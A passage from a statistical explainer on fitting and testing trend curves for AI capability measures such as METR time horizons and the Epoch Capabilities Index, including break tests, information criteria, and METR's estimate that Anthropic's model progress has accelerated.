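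Whether this delay matters depends on the size of the gain. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and an alarm is raised at three standard deviations above the old level. The limit is then 3 points above the old level for a single score and about 0.95 points for a ten-checkpoint average. After a jump of 5 points, the first new score will probably pass its limit, and the average will pass at about the second checkpoint. After a lasting gain of 1 point, each single score has only a 2.3% chance of passing, so the alarm would take 44 checkpoints on average, while the ten-checkpoint average has about an even chance of passing by the tenth. An analyst can therefore track both, using single scores to detect large jumps and the average to detect small gains.

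Alarm rules that wait for confirmation cause a similar delay. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* dates grokking with a rule that requires test accuracy of at least 98% at three evaluations in a row. This avoids false detections when accuracy fluctuates, but the analyst can't confirm the rise until at least two evaluations after accuracy first reaches 98%.

### How a log axis compresses late training

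Researchers often plot checkpoints on a logarithmic step axis, which suits power laws but compresses the end of the run. For Pythia, on an axis from step 1 to 143,000, the first 1,000 steps take up 58% of the width and the last 71,500 take up 6%. A rise from step 10,000 to 30,000 covers 9% of the axis, while an equally long rise from step 120,000 to 140,000 covers 1.3% and looks almost vertical.

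An ordinary step axis has the opposite weakness, since it squeezes the first 1,000 steps into 0.7% of the width and hides any gradual change there. Counting the training steps between the start and end of a supposed jump prevents both mistakes. If the score rose across 20 consecutive checkpoints, the gain was gradual, however steep it looks on the chart. If it rose between two consecutive checkpoints, only extra checkpoints between them could show how sudden it was.

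## Steady, accelerating or levelling off: comparing fitted curves

Several curves can fit the same scores closely and diverge only after the last one. Analysts who fitted curves to METR's time horizons have reached three different conclusions: one team fitted a curve that was already levelling off, another analyst found that the data were insufficient to settle the question, and Epoch AI found acceleration. They disagreed partly because they judged the competing curves differently.

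### Fit and the penalty for complexity

The simplest way to compare the curves is by how closely each follows the scores. The table compares a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic (which adds a t³ term), fitted by least squares to the doubling series. RSS is the residual sum of squares.

| Curve | Estimated quantities | RSS | AIC | Forecast for step 9 | Forecast for step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
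| Line | 3 | 3,796 | 55.3 | 101 | 147 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 528 | 41.5 | 167 | 372 |
| Cubic | 5 | 40 | 22.8 | 212 | 692 |
| Continued doubling | | | | 256 | 2,048 |

The cubic accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the eight scores, but its forecast for step 12 is about a third of the true value. Adding a term to a polynomial cannot raise the residual sum of squares (RSS), so a closer fit is weak evidence that the underlying trend includes that term.

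The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalize complexity. For least-squares fits, they are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

where n is the number of scores and k is the number of quantities the analyst estimates, including the size of the noise. Lower values are better. BIC penalizes complexity more heavily in long series, but with eight scores ln n is 2.08, so the two are almost the same.

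Akaike weights convert differences in AIC into shares that add up to 1. A curve whose AIC is Δ above the lowest gets e^(−Δ/2) times the weight of the best curve. Here the cubic gets 99.99% of the weight, although it is the wrong curve, because the weights compare only the listed curves and the list leaves out the exponential, which fits perfectly.

Short series need a heavier penalty. The corrected criterion, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the AIC. With eight scores, adding a fourth estimated quantity has to cut the RSS by 22% to lower the AIC, but by 69% to lower the AICc. All these criteria can only compare curves whose errors are measured on the same scale, because squared errors in minutes and in logarithms are not comparable.

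### Predicting later scores

Expanding-window validation tests a curve on scores that played no part in fitting it. The analyst fits each curve to the earliest scores, predicts what comes next, adds one more score to the fit and repeats. On the doubling series, it gives these predictions:

| Scores in the fit | Next score | Line | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 16 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 16 |
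| First 5 | 32 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 32 |
| First 6 | 64 | 30.6 | 47.1 | 64 |
| First 7 | 128 | 55.4 | 88.7 | 128 |

The linear and quadratic fits predict scores that are too low every time, and by a growing margin. A forecaster could see this after two or three rounds, without knowing the true curve.

Predicting each score from the earlier ones does not distinguish the curves when the only jump comes at the end. If seven scores of 10 are followed by an 80, every curve fits the first seven exactly, predicts 10 for the eighth and misses by 70. A short series also gives only a few prediction errors, and these are not independent, because one unusual score affects both the error in predicting it and every later fit.

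### A logistic curve through 15 models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing when the paper was published eight months later.

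Kwa and colleagues at METR rejected a logistic curve. They argued that an exponential with two constants already gave an R² of at least 0.96, and that a more flexible curve would probably overfit data from 12 frontier models. They added that the early part of a logistic curve looks very much like an exponential, so without signs of slowing nobody can tell where growth will level off.

The errors of 27 and 340 are in squared minutes, so a 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes adds about 1,000 times as much to the total as a 20% error on GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize this squared error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so its squared error in minutes was bound to be higher than that of an exponential fitted to minimize it.

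Fitting both curves in minutes brings their errors closer together. METR lists horizons from its original task suite for eight of the 15 models, and the other seven all came out before 2025. For those eight, the average squared error is about 98 for the exponential and 48 for the logistic curve, a ratio of 2 instead of 12. AIC favours the logistic curve by 3.8, but AICc, which penalises extra parameters more heavily when the sample is this small, favours the exponential by 3.6.

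The logistic curve also fits the longest horizons well but the shortest ones badly. In the eight-model fit, it puts GPT-4's horizon at about half a minute, less than a tenth of the measured value. This miss adds little to the squared error in minutes, but it would be a very large error on METR's logarithmic scale.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing fits with different error measures is unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

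### What later models did to the curve

Later models test a fitted curve better than any complexity penalty does. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 in July, so the curve's value at its inflection point in early June was about 100 minutes, and its ceiling is about 200. The eight-model fit gives a ceiling of about 240 minutes.

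| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | January 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data. Its estimate on the same suite was 289 minutes, already above the ceiling, although the interval included 200 minutes.

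The new tasks raised the horizons of recent models by varying amounts, so the later models need an allowance when compared with the curve's ceiling. The largest increase in METR's comparison of recent models was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by that much puts it between five and six hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is twice the adjusted ceiling, but its lower limit is about five hours, so that model alone does not quite rule out the curve. The lower limit for Mythos Preview is well above the adjusted ceiling.

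Measurement problems at the top of the suite are unlikely to close the gap. The alternative success curves that METR (2026) tried lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would still leave Mythos Preview above ten hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and little evidence of reliable performance. His objection affects what a 16-hour horizon means for real work, but it doesn't narrow the gap, because Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to 50% horizons.

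An exponential with METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days also fell short. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, it would have reached about seven hours in February 2026, when METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Seven hours is still well inside the interval around that estimate.

These results rule out a ceiling of a few hours, but a logistic curve with a much higher ceiling could fit all of them. The fitted ceiling depends heavily on the last few models. Adding Opus 4.5's original-suite score to the eight-model fit turns the best-fitting logistic curve into an exponential, which has no ceiling. METR gives this instability as a reason for not using logistic fits, warning that small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

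*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Ge and colleagues' curve as its main example of predicting a slowdown too early. It accepts that exponential growth always ends, but argues that this is no reason to expect it to end now. It recommends Lindy's law to someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend. This rule says that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, the rule implies that in 2026 the chance of it ending within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

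That number depends on the starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began around 2024, it was only two years old, and the same formula gives 50%. The rule is a reasonable check against being too confident that a plateau is imminent, but it can't be used to decide which of the two dates is right.

### Base and reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues also built a second model, with different inflection points. It separates the ability of the underlying language model from the gain due to reasoning, meaning training that teaches a model to work through intermediate steps before answering. The formula is

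horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. In the main version, base and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The second date was still in the future when the paper appeared, so this model allowed faster growth for longer than the single logistic curve did.

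Because the parts multiply, a new one can keep total growth going as an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which several equal logistic curves have evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, every part is growing, so the product grows fastest. The growth rate then falls as each part levels off, and the product flattens after the last inflection. They conclude that exponential progress needs a continuing supply of breakthroughs.

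In the simplified case, growth slows from the start, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter. The fitted model allows growth to speed up once, when reasoning arrives, but it would need another new component to allow a second speed-up. Ge and colleagues say that validating the assumption of multiplication will take much more work.

The reported errors also don't show that logistic components are better than exponential ones. The average squared error was 204 with logistic components and 2,875 with exponential ones. METR's plain exponential, which is the exponential version with γ₂ set to zero, had an error of 340. A more general formula can't fit worse than its own special case if both minimize the same error. The exponential version's error was more than eight times larger than METR's because Ge and colleagues fitted it to individual task results but scored it on horizons.

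The version for the ICML machine-learning conference is a position paper with a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract keeps the claim that the inflection point has passed and the more modest aim of exposing fragile forecasts. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The later horizons of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview support that call, because they tested the curve in a way that its fit to the first 15 models could not.

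### Four paths through the same results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* analyses METR's task results with one Bayesian model instead of fitting curves to finished horizon estimates. The model combines the data with prior assumptions to give a range of probable values for each unknown. It estimates every AI system's ability and every task's difficulty together. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

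The analysis then compares four paths for ability over time. A linear path means exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic path means shortening doubling times. A power-law path can bend either way, and a saturating path has a ceiling. Each path gets a leave-one-out score for how well it predicts results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, and the predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate.

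The fitted curves gave different forecasts. The table shows the average dates at which each path reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. The last column is calculated from those dates, given that going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings.

| Path | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years | Average doubling time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 | 4.4 months |
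| Power-law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 | 2.7 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 | 2.4 months |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | | |

The linear and quadratic paths reach 125 years more than two and a half years apart, although both fit the existing results about equally well. Each interval assumes that its path is correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which path to use. Across all the paths, the estimates range from July 2028 to never.

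Leave-one-out scores are poorly suited to choosing among the four curves. When one result is left out, the fit still includes many others from the same period, including later ones, so the scores mainly measure whether a curve can fill gaps, which all four can do. The curves diverge after the last model, in the period a forecast has to cover.

In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that the analysis used only METR's newer data, although results go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that the linear path and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Adding the older results did not settle the question, as the paths' scores then differed by at most about three points. It also revealed a bend, around the start of the newer data, that a single smooth path does not follow well. The analysis did not try a path with a breakpoint, so its near-tie is among smooth paths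 only.

METR's staff and the analyst also disagreed about the 80% horizon. The analysis defines it in two ways, as the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing either a task of average difficulty for that length or a randomly chosen task of that length. At 80% success, the second definition gives much shorter horizons because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For the latest model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the analyst read the two values as about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes.

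The analyst originally claimed that METR's figure reflected tasks of average difficulty. A METR researcher replied that the figure was closer to the random-task definition, because the fitted curve includes every task near a given length. The analyst withdrew the claim but doubted that the figure matched either definition.

Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model in which recent 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that the analysis exaggerated differences in difficulty by treating researchers' guesses of task length like measured times, although the guesses are noisier and cover most of the longest tasks. Using a random task instead of an average one affects the trend's level more than its shape, but it still delays the one-month 80% horizon by 20 months on the linear path and 11 on the quadratic.

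### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested forecasts directly and used more than one measure of ability. Its four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. For each, it fitted eight curves:

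| Curve | Formula for the score y |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and all others |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two joined at a breakpoint, chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Epoch AI fitted its curves to the logarithms of METR's horizons, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and the exponential means that the logarithm itself grows exponentially. It also constrained the smooth curves so that they could not bend downwards. These fits can therefore distinguish steady progress from acceleration, but they include no logistic curve to compare with Ge and colleagues' result.

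Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways:

- The first was a frontier series.
- Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- A daily version carried the best score so far forward until a new model beat it.
- The last drew a straight line between successive records and read off a value for each day. This keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

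Epoch AI fitted each curve to a starting window of data, measured the curve's errors on later data, then extended the window by one observation and repeated the process. The starting windows had at least four or five data points and ended between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the measure. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next point and for the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance to use the six-month period as the main test, so it could not pick whichever period gave the most striking result.

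Epoch AI tested how robust each ranking was by dropping single observations, or blocks covering a tenth of the daily data. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as a rough guide, not a formal significance test.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with a single line from 2023 onward. The curve that fit best across these three measures was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data.

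The result is better evidence than a close fit to past scores, but it isn't a true forecast from 2024. Although the expanding window kept later scores out of each fit, Epoch AI could see those scores when it chose its eight candidate curves in 2026. By then, the success of reasoning models was well known. Someone forecasting in early 2024 would have had no reasoning models to put on the second line.

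The split also doesn't prove that reasoning caused the change. Epoch AI notes that in the same few months, developers began using more computing power to produce answers and more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. The label "reasoning model" covers all of these changes.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line gave the best predictions. One explanation is that the test allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not targeted these conditions. If so, the acceleration is real but narrower than it appears from the other three measures, which all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and rewards are easy to assign.

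The other explanation is that WeirdML has too little data. Its results cover only about a year before reasoning models, so it might not show a bend even if there was one. Cutting the other measures down to the same period as WeirdML and comparing them with it would help separate the explanations. If the bend disappeared from the shortened series too, the lack of data would be enough to explain WeirdML's result.

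Which models are included also affects the shape of the series. In November 2026, METR published a study based on internal data from Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. The best-fitting curve may therefore differ between a frontier series of public releases and a series of the best models a developer has. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement.

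### Curves that reach infinity

The superexponential example in the first section is a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The general form is

H = A/(T − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, T is the date of the infinity, often called a singularity, and q controls how abruptly the curve turns upward. The infinity is a feature of the formula, and in practice it would mean that the curve had stopped describing the measurements.

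The statistical evidence for this shape in METR's horizons is weak. Kwa and colleagues found that a hyperbola fitted their data poorly. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models answering without written intermediate reasoning, and got an R² of 0.87 for an exponential, 0.82 for a hyperbola and 0.46 for a straight line. The first two are close, but the hyperbolic fit was much less stable under resampling because small changes in the data moved T a long way. The Bayesian analysis of METR's results also included a path with a singularity, but the estimated date hardly moved from the prior, so the data added almost no information about it.

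This happens because T and q trade off, so a later singularity with a larger q can give nearly the same curve over past dates. The table shows hyperbolas that all pass exactly through GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. The last column gives their values on the release date of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released between the other two models.

| q | Date of infinite horizon | Horizon on 24 February 2025 |
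|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2025 | 12 minutes |
| 2 | March 2026 | 28 minutes |
| 3 | September 2026 | 42 minutes |
| 5 | September 2027 | 58 minutes |
| 10 | August 2030 | 74 minutes |
| Exponential | never | 92 minutes |

METR measured a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. This interval excludes the values predicted by the first two curves and includes those predicted by all the others, whose dates for an infinite horizon range from September 2026 to never. The first three dates have now passed without an infinite horizon. As q and T grow together, the hyperbola approaches an exponential, so no set of noisy scores can rule out a singularity far enough in the future.

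A better case for a hyperbola comes from changing what the horizon measures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI with METR's human testers, whose success rates also fall as tasks get longer. It defines the human-relative horizon as the task length up to which the AI is more reliable than these people. If each group's log-odds of success are α + β·log(task length), the two lines cross where

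log(task length) = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_human − β_AI)

Both slopes are negative. If the AI starts with higher reliability and its slope becomes as shallow as the human one, the denominator reaches zero and the lines never cross. The horizon is then infinite, even though the AI's abilities are still finite. This argument does not apply to METR's 50% horizon, which would become infinite only if reliability stopped falling with task length.

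The post used AICc to compare an exponential with a hyperbola. For METR's 50% horizon, the Akaike weights were 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola, nearly a tie. For the human-relative horizon, they were 0.01 and 0.99. The post left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their measurements were doubtful, and warned that the weights were sensitive to which AI models were included. It presented the argument about slopes as stronger evidence than the weights.

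This human-relative horizon becomes unstable as a model's slope approaches the human slope, which was −0.38. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of −0.58 and a horizon of 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40 and a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post warned readers not to take that number literally. Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 36 minutes if people were assumed to complete 16-hour tasks 50% of the time, instead of the 22% that METR's fit implied.

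The projected date moved much less than the horizon. Fits made before Opus 4.5 projected that people would fall behind at every task length in September 2026 with the measured human success rates, and in December 2026 with the stronger assumption. Both dates come from the same hyperbola, so their closeness is not evidence that the hyperbola is right. METR also considers its human testers poorly motivated for long tasks, which makes the human slope uncertain.

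Accelerating curves have missed later scores too. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, included a line with ever-shorter doubling times for the 80% horizon. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, the forum user tdko noted that the line reached four hours at the end of the year. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of 27 minutes that December, about a ninth of the forecast. This counts against that line, but a curve that accelerated more slowly could still fit.

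## Changes of pace and how soon they can be detected

A score sequence can rise above its old trend in two ways. A jump raises the level once and leaves later gains unchanged, while a steeper slope makes every later gain larger. Suppose a score has risen by 10 points per step up to step 4. The table continues it once with a jump of 20 points and once with a doubled slope.

| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
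|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Doubled slope | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |

At step 6 the two series are equal, so the level alone can't show which change took place. If both continued to step 20, they would reach 220 and 360.

### Fitting two segments

One formula covers both kinds of change:

y = a + bt + D·(J + c(t − τ))

Here τ is the breakpoint, and D is 0 up to the breakpoint and 1 after it. J is the size of the jump and c is the added slope, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b.

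Leaving out J forces the two lines to meet at the breakpoint, so any jump is fitted as extra slope. For the series with the one-off jump, with the old trend held at 10 points per step, the joined fit gives a slope of 16.7 after the breakpoint and a slope ratio of 1.7, although the true ratio is 1. Estimating J gives the right ratio but requires more scores, because a jump and a slope together can fit any two later scores exactly.

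A joined fit can also put the change at the wrong date. If a score jumps by 20 points and its slope doubles from 10 to 20 at the same step, the old and new lines cross two steps before the change. If the software estimates the date, the breakpoint will tend to be too early.

### Testing a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all the scores, then separate lines to the scores before and after the date, and compares the squared residuals:

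F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2) / (RSS₂/(n − 4))

RSS₁ is the residual sum of squares for the single line, and RSS₂ is the total for the two separate lines. A large F means that fitting two lines reduces the misfit by more than would usually happen by chance.

When the doubling series is split after the fourth score, RSS₁ is 3,796 and RSS₂ is 591. F is 10.8, with a p-value of 0.024, so the test indicates a break even though the growth factor never changes. This happens because two straight lines fit a curve better than one. On a logarithmic scale, one line fits all eight scores exactly, so a second line cannot improve the fit. The Chow test therefore only makes sense on a scale where the old trend is straight.

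With a single score after the break, the analyst can extend the line fitted to the earlier scores and check whether the new score falls outside the range expected from noise. The late-jump series, which the t-test, the rank test and the Theil-Sen slope all missed, is the easiest case for this check. Suppose the first seven scores had averaged 10 with no trend and a scatter of 5 points. The 95% prediction interval for the eighth would be about 17 points either side of 10, and the actual score is 70 points above. One score can show that something changed, but not whether later gains will be larger.

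### Searching for the date

"Known" means the analyst chose the date for a reason outside the scores, such as the arrival of a new training method. If the analyst instead tries every date and keeps the one with the largest F, the ordinary threshold for F is too low.

With 12 scores and at least three on each side, there are seven possible breakpoints. Testing each one at the 5% level could raise the chance of a false alarm to as much as 35%. The true chance is lower because neighbouring breakpoints divide the scores in nearly the same way. A simple and cautious correction divides 5% by seven, which raises the threshold for F from 4.5 to 9.8. Simulating many series with no break, and searching each one in the same way, gives a more exact threshold.

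An analyst who picks a date by eye from a chart has also searched for it, even if they then test only that date. Searching also inflates the slope ratio, because it favours the date that makes the change look largest.

### The 2024 break in the ECI

Epoch AI placed a breakpoint in the ECI at April 2024. In data up to December 2025, the best score rose about 15 points a year after the breakpoint, about 90% faster than before it, so the earlier pace was just under 8 points a year. In a later estimate, with data up to September 2026, Epoch dated the faster pace from September 2024 and put it at 14 points a year.

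The five months between the two dates hardly affect the slope, but they matter for explaining the change. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, so it could not have caused a change in April. However, a joined fit can date a break too early if scores also jumped. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of about 3 points in September would move the crossing point back to April. Such a jump would be consistent with Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, in which the best fit had reasoning models starting higher as well as improving faster.

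Scores for models without reasoning training give some further support. Epoch AI's frontier table lists GPT-4o at 128.8 in May 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 135.8 in February 2025, both records among non-reasoning models. The gain works out to 9.5 points a year, closer to the old pace than to the new one. The margins of error are too wide for this to be conclusive. GPT-4o's interval alone, from 124.2 to 130.7, is nearly as wide as the whole gain.

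### The 2024 change in time horizons

METR's original report suggested that time horizons might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024, instead of every seven. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate was based on only six data points, though Kwa and colleagues counted seven frontier models.

The later fits give doubling times of 196 days for the full series and 89 days for models since 2024. Comparing the two does not measure the size of the break, because the full series includes the recent models. Compared with the pace between GPT-2 and GPT-4, about 222 days per doubling, growth is 2.5 times as fast for models since 2024 and 1.7 times as fast for models since 2023. These ratios differ only because their starting dates are a year apart.

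*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that the fast pace would be temporary. On this view, developers were rapidly shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, and growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of their spending. In a long record, such a spurt would look like a gradual jump, after which the old slope would resume at a higher level. The reported doubling time of about 3.6 months for recent models shows no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

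The overall frontier can also hide which developer sped up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), commenting after METR's report on Anthropic, argued that the 2024 break in the ECI came from OpenAI, whose models roughly doubled their pace, overtook the others and became the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, in both the ordinary ECI and Anthropic's own version.

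### How many releases a detection takes

To see how long an analyst would wait to detect a change of pace, suppose a frontier score has been rising by 15 points a year and the slope doubles to 30 on a known date. A new model comes out every two months, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the old trend is known exactly, only the excess over it matters, which grows by 2.5 points per release.

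If the fit does not allow a jump, the standard error of the added slope is 1.5/√Σs², where s is the time in years from the break to each release. For two releases, s is 1/6 and 1/3, so the standard error is 4.0 points a year, and the true added slope of 15 is 3.7 standard errors from zero. If the fit allows a jump, the standard error becomes 1.5/√Σ(s − s̄)², where s̄ is the mean of s, because the precision of the slope estimate then depends only on the spacing between the new releases.

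| Releases after the break | Months | Latest excess over the old trend | Standard errors from zero, no jump allowed | Standard errors from zero, jump allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 4 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 3.7 |

Allowing for a jump lengthens the wait for detection from four months to eight. With three releases, the expected test statistic of 2.4 is above the usual threshold of 1.96, but noise would push the actual statistic below it about a third of the time. With four releases, that would happen only about 4% of the time.

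A model that does not allow for a jump can produce a false acceleration. Suppose the slope stays at 15 points a year and the score jumps by 5 points. After two releases, the fit without a jump gives an added slope of 18 points a year, 4.5 standard errors from zero. After six releases, the false added slope shrinks to 6.9 points a year but is 7.3 standard errors from zero. More data make the wrong conclusion more significant because the test rejects the hypothesis that nothing changed, and the model's only alternative is a new slope.

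Detection takes longer in practice. If analysts have to estimate the old trend from eight earlier releases, the expected result after two releases falls from 3.7 to 2.5, even with no jump allowed. A smaller acceleration is much harder to detect. For a slope ratio of 1.3, the expected result first passes 1.96 after eight months if no jump is allowed, and after a year if one is allowed. The assumed error of 1.5 points is also rather low. It would give a 95% interval about 6 points wide, while Epoch's intervals for five non-reasoning record-holders from May 2024 to February 2025 are 5 to 13 points wide.

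Time since the break matters most for detection, because the excess over the old trend keeps growing. More frequent releases help less. If no jump is allowed, a single model released four months after the break gives 3.3 standard errors, nearly as many as the two models in the example. Extra releases matter more when the analyst has to separate a jump from a change in slope.

Ho and colleagues tested the method behind the ECI on simulated data with a built-in acceleration, and concluded that the method could detect a rapid acceleration. Simulation is useful because the true date and size of the change are known, but it can't show how the method would perform if real benchmarks depart from the assumed curve or if recent models share an error.

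The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has repeatedly had to revise its trend for cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and later shortened this to 4.7 months. At those rates, task length grows 2.8 or 5.9 times in a year. Newer models then exceeded both trends, but it takes several more releases to tell whether growth has become faster still or there was a one-time jump.

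### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most closely studied claim of a change of pace concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 5 November 2026, METR published its findings on whether AI is speeding up research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

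The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes the AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these with Epoch's public data, but few results connect the two sets, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and calculates the ratio of their slopes.

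METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote a passage in which METR compares the past year's progress on benchmarks with that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

METR also gave a broader judgment that draws on the interviews and on evidence it could not publish. As thezvi quotes it, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. This range expresses the team's uncertainty and, unlike a confidence interval, has no exact coverage rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most team members, but not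 all, reached the central conclusion.

### How the estimate depends on method

According to Brinsa, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. The table lists the main estimate alongside others from METR and from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its model releases.

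| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, with unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 deserves as much attention as the confidence interval. Brinsa explains that it comes from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that METR found most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The scores therefore give little basis for choosing among them. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. This is a practical example of Lewis's argument that distances on such a scale depend on the assumed curve.

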